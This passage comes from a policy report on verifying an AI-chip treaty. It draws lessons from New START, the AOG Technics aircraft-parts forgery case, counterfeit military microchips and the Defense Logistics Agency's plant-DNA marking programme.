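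New START expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for one more year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticizes Trump for turning the offer down and making no attempt to negotiate a successor. His administration wanted a treaty that included China. China has less reason to agree because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

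The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Negotiations had not begun by December.

### A few thousand missiles and millions of chips

In early 2018 the United States and Russia together had 1,179 deployed launchers and about 400 more that were empty, under repair or awaiting destruction, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect*. The estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide amount to nearly 13,000 for each of those launchers, deployed or not.

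Record-keeping is the easier part of that difference to handle. The two sides sent each other roughly 1.4 notifications per launcher per year. At the same rate, a chip registry would receive about 28 million notifications a year, far too many for officials to read but manageable for a computer. The number of inspection visits need not grow in proportion to the number of chips, because many chips sit together in large data centres and inspectors can check a random sample at each.

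Small errors matter more with chips than with warheads. One percent of New START's warhead limit is about 15 warheads, which would hardly alter the balance between two countries with thousands each. One percent of the world's AI chips is about 200,000, and an owner could spread them over many buildings to hide them from satellites.

A hidden missile is also of limited use without a launcher, and launchers are large, but a hidden chip needs only a server, power and cooling. If a country suspended a chip treaty as Russia suspended New START, the last registry would go out of date much faster than the missile database did, because a few trucks could empty a data hall in days, whereas Russia's silos stayed in place after the inspections stopped.

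## Paper histories of aircraft parts and the AOG Technics fraud

An airline that buys a spare engine part relies heavily on the papers that come with it to decide whether it can install the part. An American inspector at a Russian missile base could compare the number on a missile with a database that both governments kept, but airlines have no shared database of that kind.

### The release certificate

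The basic document is the authorised release certificate, which states that a part is fit to fly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses Form 8130-3, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses Form 1. A manufacturer issues one with a new part, and an approved repair shop issues one after working on a used part. The certificate names the issuing organisation, and an authorised person signs it.

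The certificate gives a part number, which identifies a design and is the same for every part made to that design. It gives a serial number only if the part has one, and bolts, washers and seals usually don't. One certificate can cover a bag of bolts without identifying the individual bolts.

Serial numbers are most useful when a fault affects only some copies of a part. In 2023 the FAA ordered airlines to replace certain turbine disks in the LEAP-1A, an engine made by CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and the French company Safran. The order also barred anyone from installing a disk with listed part and serial numbers. CFM later identified more parts made from suspect material, so the FAA (2025) issued a new order to cover those too. Without serial numbers, airlines might have had to remove every disk of that design.

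### The life of a turbine disk

A turbine disk is the heavy metal wheel that holds a ring of turbine blades. Each flight heats and strains it, and the damage builds up. If a disk breaks, the debris can burst out of the engine and damage the aircraft, as EASA warned in a notice that AirInsight quotes. The engine's designers therefore set a limit on the disk's life, which the regulator approves. The limit is usually a number of cycles, each roughly one flight, and the airline must retire the disk at that limit even if it still looks good.

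On many engines the limit also depends on the thrust rating, the maximum power at which the airline runs the engine. A hypothetical disk might have a limit of 20,000 cycles at a lower rating and 15,000 at a higher one. The first airline flies it for 6,000 cycles at the lower rating, which uses 30% of its life. A second airline flies it for 4,500 cycles at the higher rating, which uses another 30%. If the manufacturer's rule is to add the shares, 40% of the disk's life is left, or 6,000 cycles at the higher rating.

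If the first airline's records are missing, the disk appears to have used only 30% of its life, and a buyer who runs it at the higher rating will expect another 10,500 cycles. The disk will actually reach its limit after 6,000, so it could make 4,500 flights beyond that limit. If the buyer knows that the disk has already flown 10,500 cycles but wrongly assumes that they were all at the lower rating, the buyer will expect 7,125 more cycles at the higher rating, which is 1,125 too many. An inspection may find a crack in the disk, but it can't show how many flights the disk has made.

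Aviation rules generally require an airline to know only the current status of such a part (its life limit, how much of that life it has used and how much is left). But buyers want proof, so they ask for a "back-to-birth" record that accounts for every cycle since the disk left the factory. *Guidance Material and Best Practices for Life-Limited Parts (LLPs) Traceability* (2020), from the airlines' trade association IATA, describes what this record contains. Birth documents show that the disk was new, with zero cycles. Documents from each airline list every engine and aircraft that carried the disk, with the dates, thrust ratings and cycles flown. The airline records the disk's status when the engine enters a repair shop, and the shop records it at the end of the visit, so that a later buyer can see whether the shop swapped the disk.

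The price of a used disk depends on its remaining life, so a seller can gain by leaving a few thousand cycles out of its record. The paperwork makes this fairly hard, because airlines also record the aircraft's total flights each time they install or remove a disk. If the aircraft made 2,000 flights between those dates, the disk's record should show 2,000 more cycles. To hide some of them, an airline would also have to falsify the aircraft's log and the records of other life-limited parts that flew on the same aircraft. Chip inspectors could similarly check a chip's history against the separate history of the server that held it.

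The chain is weaker when a leasing company repossesses an aircraft from an airline that can no longer produce records. IATA's guidance then accepts records certified by an engineering firm that the leasing company has hired. That firm did not operate the flights, and its client may well want to sell the parts.

IATA also complains that buyers keep asking for extra documents, many with no obvious purpose, and that owners cannot later obtain papers that nobody requested at the time. Sound parts lose value as a result. IATA represents airlines, which would like this trade to be cheaper, but the problem is real. IATA's own template was meant to apply from 2020 and did not require owners of older parts to reconstruct their earlier history. A chip treaty would face the same gap in the records of existing chips.

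### What a buyer takes on trust

A buyer's staff can look the part over and compare its numbers with the certificate. For a life-limited part, they can also check that the dates leave no gaps and the cycles add up. These checks show whether the papers agree with one another and with the part. To find out whether the organisation named on the certificate really issued it, somebody has to contact that organisation.

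Many parts also pass through brokers, who buy and resell them without making or repairing anything. Factories and repair shops need a regulator's approval to issue release certificates, but brokers don't, because they only pass on certificates that others have issued. Private bodies accredit brokers, but accreditation is voluntary.

### AOG Technics

AOG Technics was a British broker that began supplying parts for passenger aircraft engines in 2015. Its listed office was in central London, but its director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, ran the fraud from a home office in Surrey. The Serious Fraud Office, the UK agency that prosecuted him, gives the official account in *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Between January 2019 and July 2023, AOG sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged release certificates, for £6.9 million. Most were for the CFM56, the world's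 most widely used commercial aircraft engine, which powers older Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. Thousands of the parts were second-hand, according to Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case*.

Zamora Yrala altered genuine certificates on his home computer. He also made false shipping records to suggest that AOG had bought its parts directly from manufacturers such as Safran, and he invented sales and quality managers whose names appeared on emails and documents. The parts sold for an average of about £115 each. At that price, a buyer with a plausible certificate has little reason to spend an hour confirming where a part came from.

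Mechanics at TAP Air Portugal's maintenance subsidiary finally noticed that a damper, a part that reduces vibration, showed signs of wear although it was documented as new (Petersen 2023, *Fake Boeing and Airbus Engine Parts Found*). On 21 June 2023 TAP raised this with Safran, which quickly established that the certificate was forged. The signature did not belong to any Safran employee, and the reference and order numbers were wrong.

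So the first clue came from the appearance of the damper itself, more than four years after the forgeries began. If it had looked new, the fraud might have gone on much longer.

TAP had also bought bushings from AOG for a different engine, GE's CF6. The FAA's *Unapproved Parts Notification* (2023) lists ways to recognise the forged certificates that came with them. The forgeries described the part as "Bushing" instead of "BUSHING SHRD (IGV)", omitted a standard passage about the installer's responsibilities, and used bold type in boxes where GE does not. A forger with a genuine GE certificate to copy could have avoided all of these careless mistakes. Future forgers could also use the FAA's notice to correct them.

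### The search for the parts

On 4 August 2023 the British and European regulators warned the industry about parts from AOG Technics. EASA's *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics* asked airlines, repair shops and distributors to search their records for parts that had come from AOG directly or indirectly. For each part, they were asked to check with the organisation named on the certificate that it had issued the document. If it had not, they should set the part aside, or replace it if it was already in an engine. AOG had not told EASA where it got the parts or the certificates.

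Nobody had a list of where the 60,000 parts had gone, so the manufacturers depended partly on the forger's records to find them. CFM took AOG to court, and the High Court ordered AOG to hand over its sales documents, as Airport Technology reports.

After that disclosure, CFM's count of engines containing AOG parts stood at 126. By then CFM and GE had identified 92 forged EASA certificates and one forged Chinese certificate, covering 61 part numbers on the CFM56, plus two forged FAA certificates for CF6 parts. FlightGlobal, which gives these figures, adds that 16 of the engines were in workshops associated with CFM. CFM, which made the engine, checked all 587 of its outside suppliers of materials and found four cases in which its own facilities had accepted AOG parts with forged papers.

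Airlines in Britain and elsewhere grounded planes, and CFM offered to remove the parts for free. The Serious Fraud Office says manufacturers and airlines, including American Airlines and Ethiopian Airlines, lost more than £39.3 million. That is nearly six times what AOG charged for the parts. CFM said it knew of no operational problem caused by the parts.

Most of the suspect parts were items without serial numbers, such as bolts, nuts, washers, dampers and seals, and CFM knew of no forged papers for life-limited parts. This is some evidence that the back-to-birth records kept for such parts deter forgers, because faking a disk's history means inventing a series of airlines, aircraft and repair visits that a buyer can check. But AOG may simply have preferred cheap parts that attracted less attention. An AI chip costs enough to justify a record like a disk's, and a registry would probably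 work poorly if it tracked chips as loosely as washers.

The Serious Fraud Office opened its investigation in October 2023, working with the Portuguese authorities, and carried out a search and arrest operation that December. It charged Zamora Yrala with fraudulent trading in May 2025. He pleaded guilty on 1 December 2025, and on 23 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. The maximum sentence was ten years, according to Bloomberg's *Director Pleads Guilty to Fraud Over Fake Plane Parts Sales* (2025). The Serious Fraud Office's case page, *AOG Technics Ltd* (2024), which the agency updated on the day of the sentence, notes that its proceeds of crime case was continuing.

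### What the industry changed

In February 2024, manufacturers, airlines and repair companies, including Boeing, Airbus, GE Aerospace, Safran and Delta, formed the Aviation Supply Chain Integrity Coalition. Its report that October made 13 recommendations. GE Aerospace's *Coalition Delivers Report to Help Prevent Future Unapproved Parts* (2024) groups them under stronger vendor accreditation, digital documents and signatures, and better parts tracing.

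A year later the coalition surveyed its members and other companies. According to GE Aerospace's *Aviation Coalition Report Shows Progress Implementing Recommendations to Prevent Unapproved Parts* (2025), 90% of respondents were using suppliers that met the voluntary accreditation standards. Seventy percent had taken some action towards digital certificates and similar tools, and the rest intended to. The companies were describing their own efforts, and "some action" can mean very little. The more concrete changes include a GE tool that checks who signed a certificate and whether that person works for the issuer and has authority to sign. This check would have caught the certificate for TAP's damper. The coalition has also encouraged companies to control their scrap better, which makes it harder for traders to obtain worn-out parts to sell.

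In October 2025 Boeing made the first shipment with a digital Form 8130-3. It serviced a 737 battery in Florida and sent it to Southwest Airlines in Dallas, while the certificate travelled separately through Aeroxchange's data platform. Boeing planned to extend the method to its eight other service centres as the FAA authorised each one. The project was still a pilot, and Aviation Week's *First Electronic 8130-3 Issued, Marking Digital Records Milestone* reports that digital certificates will coexist with paper ones while companies make the change. During that time forgers can keep using paper. Buyers will get the full benefit only when they can refuse parts that lack digital certificates, which small suppliers may take years to adopt.

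### Tying a certificate to a piece of metal

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given document, and that anyone can check. If somebody changes the document, the signature no longer matches it. A buyer who checked the signature would therefore detect a genuine certificate that had been altered, as Zamora Yrala's were.

The signature on a digital certificate shows who issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it since, but it cannot show that the part in the box is the one the certificate describes. Boeing (2025) therefore overstates what the certificate does when it says that it creates a verifiable record of a part's authenticity throughout its life.

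A broker could buy a hundred new washers with a properly signed certificate, sell them and keep a copy of the file. The broker could then send that copy to another customer with a hundred worn washers from a scrapped engine, and the customer would check the signature and find nothing wrong. Stopping the broker from doing this repeatedly would require a registry of transfers as well as a signature, to count how many washers had been sold under each certificate. Alternatively, the issuer could send both the part and the certificate directly to the user, as Boeing did with the battery. But that shipment involved no broker, so it did not test the case that AOG had exploited.

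Serial numbers make the trick harder. The broker would have to put a genuine disk's number on a different disk, and two disks with the same number would then be in circulation. Somebody could notice the duplicate, but only by comparing both owners' records. The number itself offers limited protection because anyone with the right tools can engrave it.

The issuer of a certificate can also be wrong or dishonest. In February 2025 the FAA warned that gaskets from CFS Aeroproducts might not meet the approved design "regardless of the accompanying certification" (*Unapproved Parts Notification*, 2025), and a signature on the certificate would not have changed that. EASA's advice to ask the issuer has the same limit. Asking worked in the AOG case because Safran wanted to expose the forgery, but a state-owned manufacturer could be told to confirm a false certificate.

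A stronger link would need a measurement of the part itself. The manufacturer could measure a random feature that is hard to reproduce and include the reading in the signed certificate, and a buyer could repeat the measurement on delivery. American researchers tried to identify missile casings in much this way, but their scanner too often failed to match a casing to its earlier scan. An engine part would probably be harder still to identify, because heat, wear and repairs change it. A chip has an advantage because it can hold its own secret key.

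Even a perfect link between a part and its papers would not prevent diversion, because a release certificate covers whether the part is fit to fly, not who may fly it. In August 2026 a Florida jury convicted Alexander Mamonov, a former Aeroflot employee, of illegally exporting more than $900,000 worth of American aircraft parts to Russia and its state-owned airline. Prosecutors said that he and a partner had told suppliers the parts were going to countries such as China and the United Arab Emirates, according to IANS's *Russian convicted of smuggling US jet parts* (2026). Smugglers have also used false end-user papers to obtain AI servers.

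Airlines also have a strong reason to want the papers to be accurate, because a bad part could crash one of their planes. TAP's mechanics questioned the damper for that reason, and an honest airline will not install a part without papers. The owner of a smuggled AI chip has no such worry, because the chip runs just as well without a certificate.

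## Counterfeit military microchips and plant-DNA marking, 2005 to 2026

AOG Technics passed off worn engine parts as new by forging their papers. Sellers of counterfeit microchips do much the same, but they can also disguise the goods more easily, because wear hardly shows on a chip and buyers mostly rely on the printing on its case. From 2005 to 2008, American defence suppliers reported rising numbers of these chips. The Defense Logistics Agency, which provides about 90% of the US military's repair parts, responded in 2012 by requiring its suppliers to mark chips with plant-derived DNA.

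### Kinds of counterfeit chip

The die of an ordinary chip sits in a plastic or ceramic package with metal leads that connect it to a circuit board. The manufacturer prints a part number on the package to identify the design, and a date code to show when it made the chip. Many of these chips have no serial number.

A recycled chip is taken off an old circuit board and sold as new. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (Talukder, Ferdaus and Rahman, 2021) cites an estimate that recycled chips make up more than 80% of the counterfeit market. A relabelled chip has the markings of a better one, such as a version that withstands more extreme temperatures. An out-of-specification chip failed the manufacturer's tests but was sold anyway. A cloned chip is an unauthorised copy, made from a stolen design or from one the counterfeiter worked out by taking a real chip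 apart. An overproduced chip is one that a factory made beyond the designer's order and sold itself.

Overproduction is the most worrying of these for a treaty. An overproduced chip has the right design and comes off the right production line, so a laboratory comparing it with an authorised chip may find no difference. It is illegitimate only because nobody authorised it, and under a treaty it would be an undeclared item.

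Talukder and colleagues tried to identify chips without using marks. When SRAM, a common type of memory chip, powers up, each of its cells settles at 0 or 1, and the pattern depends partly on the chip's design and the factory that made it. The team tested 345 chips from five major manufacturers. On a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications, their method scored 93% for the manufacturer and 71% for the part number. It could help a buyer pick out relabelled chips, although it would still get many part numbers wrong. The method would probably accept an overproduced chip, because such a chip has the genuine design and comes from the genuine factory.

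### Why old weapons were exposed

The military keeps weapons for decades, but manufacturers stop making most chips much sooner. If a chip fails in a 20-year-old aircraft, its manufacturer may no longer sell a replacement. The military or its contractor may then have to buy one from an independent broker, who often cannot show where the chip came from.

One chip that cost about $100 went into 158 weapon systems, any of which would stop working if the chip failed, according to Metz's *Combating Counterfeiting Program*, a presentation for the Defense Logistics Agency.

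Counterfeiters had a plentiful supply of used chips from scrapped electronics. *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012) describes how the United States and other countries shipped this scrap to China, where workers in cities such as Shantou took it apart by hand. The workers sometimes washed the chips in a dirty river and dried them on the pavement. Counterfeiters then sanded off the old markings, recoated the tops to hide the scratches and printed new part numbers and date codes.

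A recycled chip may work well when it is installed, but the chip maker Xilinx told the committee that predicting how much life such a chip had left could be next to impossible. Military buyers worry about this because they need reliable parts. Treaty inspectors would have much less reason to care whether an AI chip was new, since a used one can still train a model.

### The Senate inquiry

The Commerce Department surveyed 387 companies and organisations in the military supply chain. They reported 3,868 counterfeit incidents in 2005 and 9,356 in 2008. Some of that increase may have come from better detection, and nobody had a reliable total. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in 2010 that the Defense Department had limited ability to determine how far counterfeits had spread.

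In March 2011 the Senate Armed Services Committee opened an investigation. Its staff asked some large defense contractors and testing companies for every suspected case of counterfeiting over two years, and received about 1,800, covering a million parts. They traced about 100 of these back through the supply chain. More than 70% led to China, and most of the rest led to places in Britain and Canada known for reselling Chinese parts. The committee did not describe the 100 as a random sample, so the percentage is only a rough guide to the other 1,700.

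In one case, transistors from a company in Shenzhen ended up in the night-vision system of a Navy helicopter. The company had sold them to a British distributor, which sold them to a company in California, which sold them to Thomson Broadcast in Massachusetts. Thomson sent them to a recycling company among 72 pounds of surplus parts described as scrap. The recycler thought the packaging looked original, so it sold them as new to a Texas subcontractor, which supplied Raytheon.

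The recycler later offered parts from the same lot to two other customers, who both turned them down because of the parts' condition. A laboratory hired by one of these customers told the recycler that the parts were suspected counterfeits. The recycler did not pass the warning on to the Texas company.

In another case, a chip fell out of its socket and rattled inside an ice detector on a Boeing aircraft. BAE Systems, which made the detector, examined other chips from the same lot and found bent leads, inconsistent markings and different sizes. It warned Boeing in January 2010, but Boeing did not tell the Navy until August 2011. According to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012), seven detectors with suspect chips also went into commercial 737s. BAE had bought the chips from Tandex Test Labs, so having a testing laboratory in the supply chain evidently did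 not guarantee that chips were genuine.

A third contractor, L-3, noticed a problem when the failure rate of a memory chip rose from 8.5% to 27%. By then it had installed chips from the suspect lot in more than 500 cockpit displays. As in the AOG case, the fraud was discovered from the parts themselves after the paperwork had failed to reveal it.

The committee also tried to send staff to mainland China. An embassy official warned that unfavourable findings could damage relations between the two countries, and the Chinese government refused the staff entry. Unlike the American inspectors who visited Russian missile bases, the staff had no right to enter. The committee could therefore name companies in Shenzhen but could not find out who supplied them. A chip treaty would have the same problem if it gave inspectors access to sales records in one country but no right to follow those records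 into another.

### Sixteen undercover purchases

The committee asked GAO to find out how easily it could buy counterfeit parts. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes the investigation, which ran from August 2011 to February 2012. GAO invented a company, with a website and fictitious employees, and applied to join three internet platforms where vendors sell military-grade parts. Two accepted it. One of the two asked for business references but never contacted the ones GAO invented.

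GAO then placed 16 orders. Seven were for real but rare or obsolete parts. Five used real part numbers with date codes later than the last year of production, so no genuine part could match the order. Four used part numbers that had never existed.

Across the two platforms, 396 vendors responded, 334 of them in China. GAO chose among the cheapest offers and bought all 16 parts from vendors in China. An independent laboratory, SMT Corp., examined the 12 parts with real part numbers and judged every one a suspected counterfeit. Vendors also filled all four orders for parts that did not exist.

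Visual inspection raised suspicions about all 12 parts. The laboratory found problems with ten under an electron microscope and with nine when it exposed the dies. One order contained dies from a competing manufacturer. But 11 parts soldered normally and 11 had the right dimensions, so a buyer who ran only those two checks would have accepted nearly all 12.

GAO warned that its sample could not be used to estimate how common counterfeits were, because it had ordered parts that were hard or impossible to find and then chosen among the cheapest offers. The purchases do show that a buyer who shopped this way could easily end up with counterfeits. Forty vendors also offered to fill orders for invalid part numbers.

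### Section 818

President Obama signed a defence act on 31 December 2011, according to a history of the legislation by ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts. Section 818 of the act required the Defense Department to define counterfeit electronic parts, focus its precautions where the risk was greatest and report suspected counterfeits.

The act also gave contractors a financial reason to avoid counterfeit parts. Before it passed, the government had paid nearly $2.7 million to fix missile computers containing suspect memory chips. Section 818 generally barred contractors from charging the government for counterfeit parts or the work of replacing them. The government could also suspend contractors that repeatedly failed to detect counterfeits, or bar them from future contracts.

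GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) describes rules that, from 2014, made large defence contractors maintain systems for detecting and avoiding counterfeits and require the same of their subcontractors. Contractors had 60 days to report a suspected counterfeit to GIDEP, a database that government and industry share. A contractor could recover replacement costs if the Department of Defense had approved its detection system, the government had supplied the part and the contractor had reported the problem in time.

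The standards that the Defense Logistics Agency used told it to buy from the original manufacturer or an authorised supplier whenever possible. A buyer who had to use an independent distributor was supposed to consider extra tests, depending on the supplier and how critical the part was. This is sensible advice, because 88% of the suppliers that counterfeit reports named between 2011 and 2015 were independent distributors. (Almost half the reports named no supplier at all.)

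For AI chips, the same approach would mean keeping an unbroken record from the foundry and giving extra scrutiny to any chip that had left the authorised chain. A government that controlled an authorised supplier could still get around this.

### How plant-DNA marking works

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units, whose order can serve as a code. Applied DNA Sciences, a company in Stony Brook, New York, made marks for chips from plant DNA. Talukder, Menon and colleagues explain in *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) that such marks are made by mixing plant DNA to create a new sequence, which is applied to the chip's package with ink.

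According to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014), the original rule required each supplier to obtain DNA unique to it and either mix the DNA into the ink it already used for part numbers or add an invisible mark. The supplier also had to keep documents showing that it had marked the chips.

Someone checking a chip in the field uses a hand-held scanner to see whether it has the mark. For a stronger test, they swab the mark and send the swab to a laboratory. The laboratory would normally copy the tiny amount of DNA many times, then check whether it matches the sequence on file.

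The DNA sequence identifies the supplier that marked the chip, and all of that supplier's chips can have the same sequence. If 10,000 chips have a supplier's mark and somebody marks another 1,000 with the same ink, the laboratory will get the same result from all 11,000. Because the agency expects chips to share a sequence, finding two that match doesn't reveal a forgery, as finding two guns with the same serial number would.

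### The trials

The agency spent 18 months on research before it introduced the rule. In the first trial, an American manufacturer marked about 14,000 chips over roughly two months without changing its production process. According to Metz, the laboratory correctly identified every sample as marked or unmarked. A second trial, at a large overseas factory, marked more than 350,000 chips.

The agency also paid Battelle, a large non-profit research organisation, to try to defeat the mark. Battelle's researchers tried to transfer marks onto unmarked items. They also tried to find and copy a mark's hidden code by sequencing DNA extracted from it. None of their more than 400 attempts succeeded.

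That is a good result, and stronger evidence than there was for most of the missile tags the Pentagon tested in the early 1990s. If the 400 attempts had been independent trials of equal difficulty, zero successes would suggest a success rate below about 0.75%. But we can learn little from repeated attempts with the same methods about how a better-equipped attacker would do with a new one. A state laboratory could buy thousands of marked chips to practise on and work on the problem for years.

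An easier way to forge the mark is to get hold of the ink. The Defense Logistics Agency knew this was a risk, and in its *RFI for DNA Marking Technologies* (2012) it asked companies with alternative technologies how they would stop manufacturers, distributors or anyone else from diverting or misusing the marking material.

### The mandate and its opponents

On 23 August 2012, the Defense Logistics Agency announced in a notice, *DNA Authentication Marking on Items in FSC 5962*, that new microcircuit contracts would require the plant-DNA mark. The rule applied first to replacements that imitate discontinued chips, and from November to all new microcircuit contracts. Suppliers had to get the DNA from Applied DNA Sciences or one of its licensees. Two months later, when the agency asked about alternatives, it described Applied DNA Sciences as the "single known source" of a proven, ready-to-use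 botanical mark.

The rule covered individual chips that the agency bought directly, but not chips already on circuit boards. A missing mark on a chip inside a weapon therefore proved very little.

Distributors and approved testing companies also had to mark chips, although they had not made them. Unlike the other eligible suppliers, the testing companies did not need a full provenance record. A valid mark could therefore mean that the original manufacturer had vouched for its own chip, or only that a testing company had examined a chip of uncertain origin and found nothing wrong.

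The agency did not expect the costs to be significant and thought they would fall as more companies adopted the technology. In December 2012 it decided to repay suppliers for an annual licence, which covered the DNA, ink, training, detectors and authentication service. It argued that counterfeiters kept changing their methods, so it needed DNA marking as well as product tests, reputable suppliers and software to spot unusual purchases. It acknowledged that DNA marking was "not the single cure" for counterfeits.

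Many chip makers and authorised distributors objected because they saw no reason to spend money proving that their own chips were genuine. In *DNA marking of ICs still causing discontent* (McHale, 2015), Dan Deisz of Rochester Electronics, one of the most vocal critics, said that authorised suppliers refused to use the mark and brokers took their place. By his account, the agency went from buying 80% of these chips from authorised suppliers to buying 80% from brokers, and its costs doubled within six quarters.

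If Deisz was right, an anti-counterfeiting rule pushed the agency towards its riskiest suppliers. There is reason for some caution about his figures, because Rochester is an authorised supplier and loses business when the agency buys from brokers. But the agency's later explanation partly supports him. It said that dropping the requirement for suppliers would ensure maximum participation by them, which suggests that too many had stayed away.

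A treaty would give governments more leverage over chip makers than the agency had. The agency later expected to mark only about 85,000 chips a year, and a manufacturer could easily afford to lose that business. Under a treaty, a government could make marking a legal condition of selling or exporting any AI chip.

### Marking moves in-house

On 15 December 2014 the agency began marking the chips itself at its test centre in Columbus, Ohio. Circuits Assembly, a trade magazine, reports that suppliers no longer had to apply DNA and the agency stopped paying for new licences. For every order, suppliers now had to provide a record tracing the chips to their original manufacturer or, if they had none, qualify as approved testers.

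The agency said this would cut costs and delivery times. CHIPS's *Defense Logistics Agency launches DNA marking capability* (2015) adds that it would help with fraud investigations. Investigators had often struggled to identify a chip's supplier once the chip was out of its packaging and in a weapon or a repair-shop bin. According to the agency, a swab from the new mark would lead them to the supplier, part number, lot and contract.

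Lee Mathiesen of Lansdale Semiconductor, the other critic McHale interviewed, disputed this. He said the agency put the same DNA on every chip, whatever its source, and asked how that could make the chips traceable. The agency's account makes sense if it used a different code for each supplier or contract, or if something else on the chip linked it to a more detailed record. If every chip had the same code and investigators used the printed lot number to tell chips apart, they would be relying on a marking that counterfeiters change.

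Mathiesen also objected that technicians had to take each chip out of its protective packaging to mark it, which could damage the chip. He believed most manufacturers would not honour the warranty afterwards. Deisz said some contractors and military programme managers would no longer take chips from the agency because they did not trust them.

*DNA marking technology improves quality through fraud prevention* (Jones, 2016) reports that by September 2016 the Columbus laboratory had marked more than 120,000 chips, and more than 700,000 marked chips were in circulation. The laboratory was therefore marking roughly 67,000 chips a year, somewhat fewer than the 85,000 it had expected. The two trials had marked over 360,000 chips, which may account for about half of those in circulation.

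### Did the marks reduce counterfeiting?

No public study measures whether DNA marking reduced the number of counterfeits. The trials showed that a laboratory could recognise the marks, and the number of marked chips shows how widely the agency used them. Neither shows how many counterfeits the agency would have bought without the marks.

Reports of suspected counterfeits did fall. Defense agencies and contractors filed 526 with GIDEP in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, mostly in the first two years. But the early numbers were temporarily high because attention from Congress had led contractors to search their old stock. Officials attributed part of the later fall to better choice of distributors. Section 818 and the agency's own restrictions on suppliers also came at about the same time as the DNA rule, so the effects of the three would be hard to separate.

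The Defense Logistics Agency's reporting was particularly poor. It filed only nine of the 526 reports, including none in 2014 and one in 2015. GAO also looked at 268 reports in another military database that officials had labelled as suspected counterfeits. The agency had to decide whether to pass 148 of these on to GIDEP, and GAO could identify only one that it had passed on. The agency required much stronger evidence than the Navy before it reported a part as counterfeit, and it sometimes reported suspect parts only as failing to meet specifications.

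ERAI, which allows anonymous reporting, received more than 4,000 reports of suspect electronic parts from 2011 to 2015. GAO did not check the reliability of that figure, which included commercial parts. Still, the gap suggests the official count missed a great deal. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about counterfeits, and a chip registry that depended on voluntary reports of missing or suspicious chips would probably miss many too.

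The agency could have tested the marks more directly by secretly mixing known counterfeits into deliveries and comparing how many its staff caught with and without the DNA check. An international inspectorate could run the same kind of test on its own inspectors before relying on a new mark.

### When the marker is wrong or dishonest

Suppose a broker forges a provenance record and delivers 500 recycled chips, cleaned up well enough to pass the tests in Columbus. Technicians then mark them with DNA. Five years later, a mechanic scans one and a laboratory correctly confirms that the mark is authentic, but the chip is still counterfeit. The mark shows that the agency handled and accepted the chip, so it can be no more reliable than the checks done before marking.

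The mark could still help at that point if the code identified the contract, because investigators could then find the broker and look for the other 499 chips. Applied DNA Sciences told McHale that its technology was a traceability tool and did not stop counterfeits, which is a fairer description than the agency's references to authentic parts.

A party that applies the marks dishonestly is harder to deal with. If a treaty had each country mark its own AI chips with ink supplied by an international body, a government could declare 100,000 chips, dilute the ink and mark 110,000. All of them would pass a laboratory test. Inspectors could weigh the ink before and after marking, but each mark needs so little that they might be unable to tell the missing ink from ordinary waste.

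If the government instead hid the extra 10,000 chips without marking them, inspectors who found them could use the missing marks as evidence, but only if every legitimate chip was supposed to be marked.

International inspectors could apply the marks themselves and keep control of the ink. A mark would then show that inspectors had handled the chip, provided nobody had stolen or copied the DNA. The marks would resemble the seals that Russian inspectors put on American bombers. Inspectors would still need a way to tell chips apart, such as a serial number or a tag with its own random pattern. They would also need a count of the chips that did not depend on the host government.

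### The supplier leaves and the agency looks for alternatives

In 2014 the Defense Logistics Agency said Applied DNA Sciences had shown that it was viable and stable, and that there were contingency plans in case a main supplier could no longer deliver. The company announced in February 2025 that it was winding down its DNA tagging business. SecuringIndustry's *Applied DNA abandons DNA authentication business* reports that sales had been volatile and never grew much. One obstacle was that customers needed special readers, while an ordinary smartphone can read some competing marks.

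Applied DNA Sciences was still ending its tagging activities in accordance with customer agreements when it published *APDN Reports Third Quarter Fiscal 2025 Financial Results* (2025). It has since renamed itself BNB Plus and adopted a strategy of holding cryptocurrency (Applied DNA Sciences, *Applied DNA Rebrands as BNB Plus Corp*).

On 21 April 2026 the Defense Logistics Agency published a request for information about other ways to mark chips, *Microcircuit Traceability & Counterfeit Mitigation* (2026). The agency says it needs to trace individual chips to their original vendor once they are out of their packaging. It asked for technologies that meet or exceed the standard of plant DNA, which it says it has used since 2015 for authentication and contract traceability. Companies had until 22 May to respond with a technical approach, a five-year cost estimate and suggestions for improving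 a draft statement of work.

The requirements summarised in the Defense Logistics Agency's *RFI* (2026) include a durable mark that does not damage the chip, works on various surfaces and can be applied to up to 10,000 chips within seven days. A contractor that kept up that pace would mark about 520,000 chips a year, far more than the Columbus laboratory used to. The summary still names Applied DNA Sciences as the current provider of the ink. The agency did not say why it wanted alternatives, but its supplier's departure is an obvious reason.

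The request was market research and did not commit the agency to buying anything. The agency still relies partly on paper provenance records to guard against counterfeits. The Defense Logistics Agency's *DLAD Procurement Notes* (2026), in force since July, require these records to name every intermediary between the manufacturer and the government, and to include date codes, lot codes or serial numbers when available.

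A treaty might have to last for decades, so depending on one company's ink would be risky. The parties would need a second supplier, or the right and the knowledge to make the material themselves. They would also have to keep old marks readable after the technology changed. Serial numbers are much better in this respect, because anyone can still read a number stamped on a gun in 1968.

### DARPA's SHIELD chiplet

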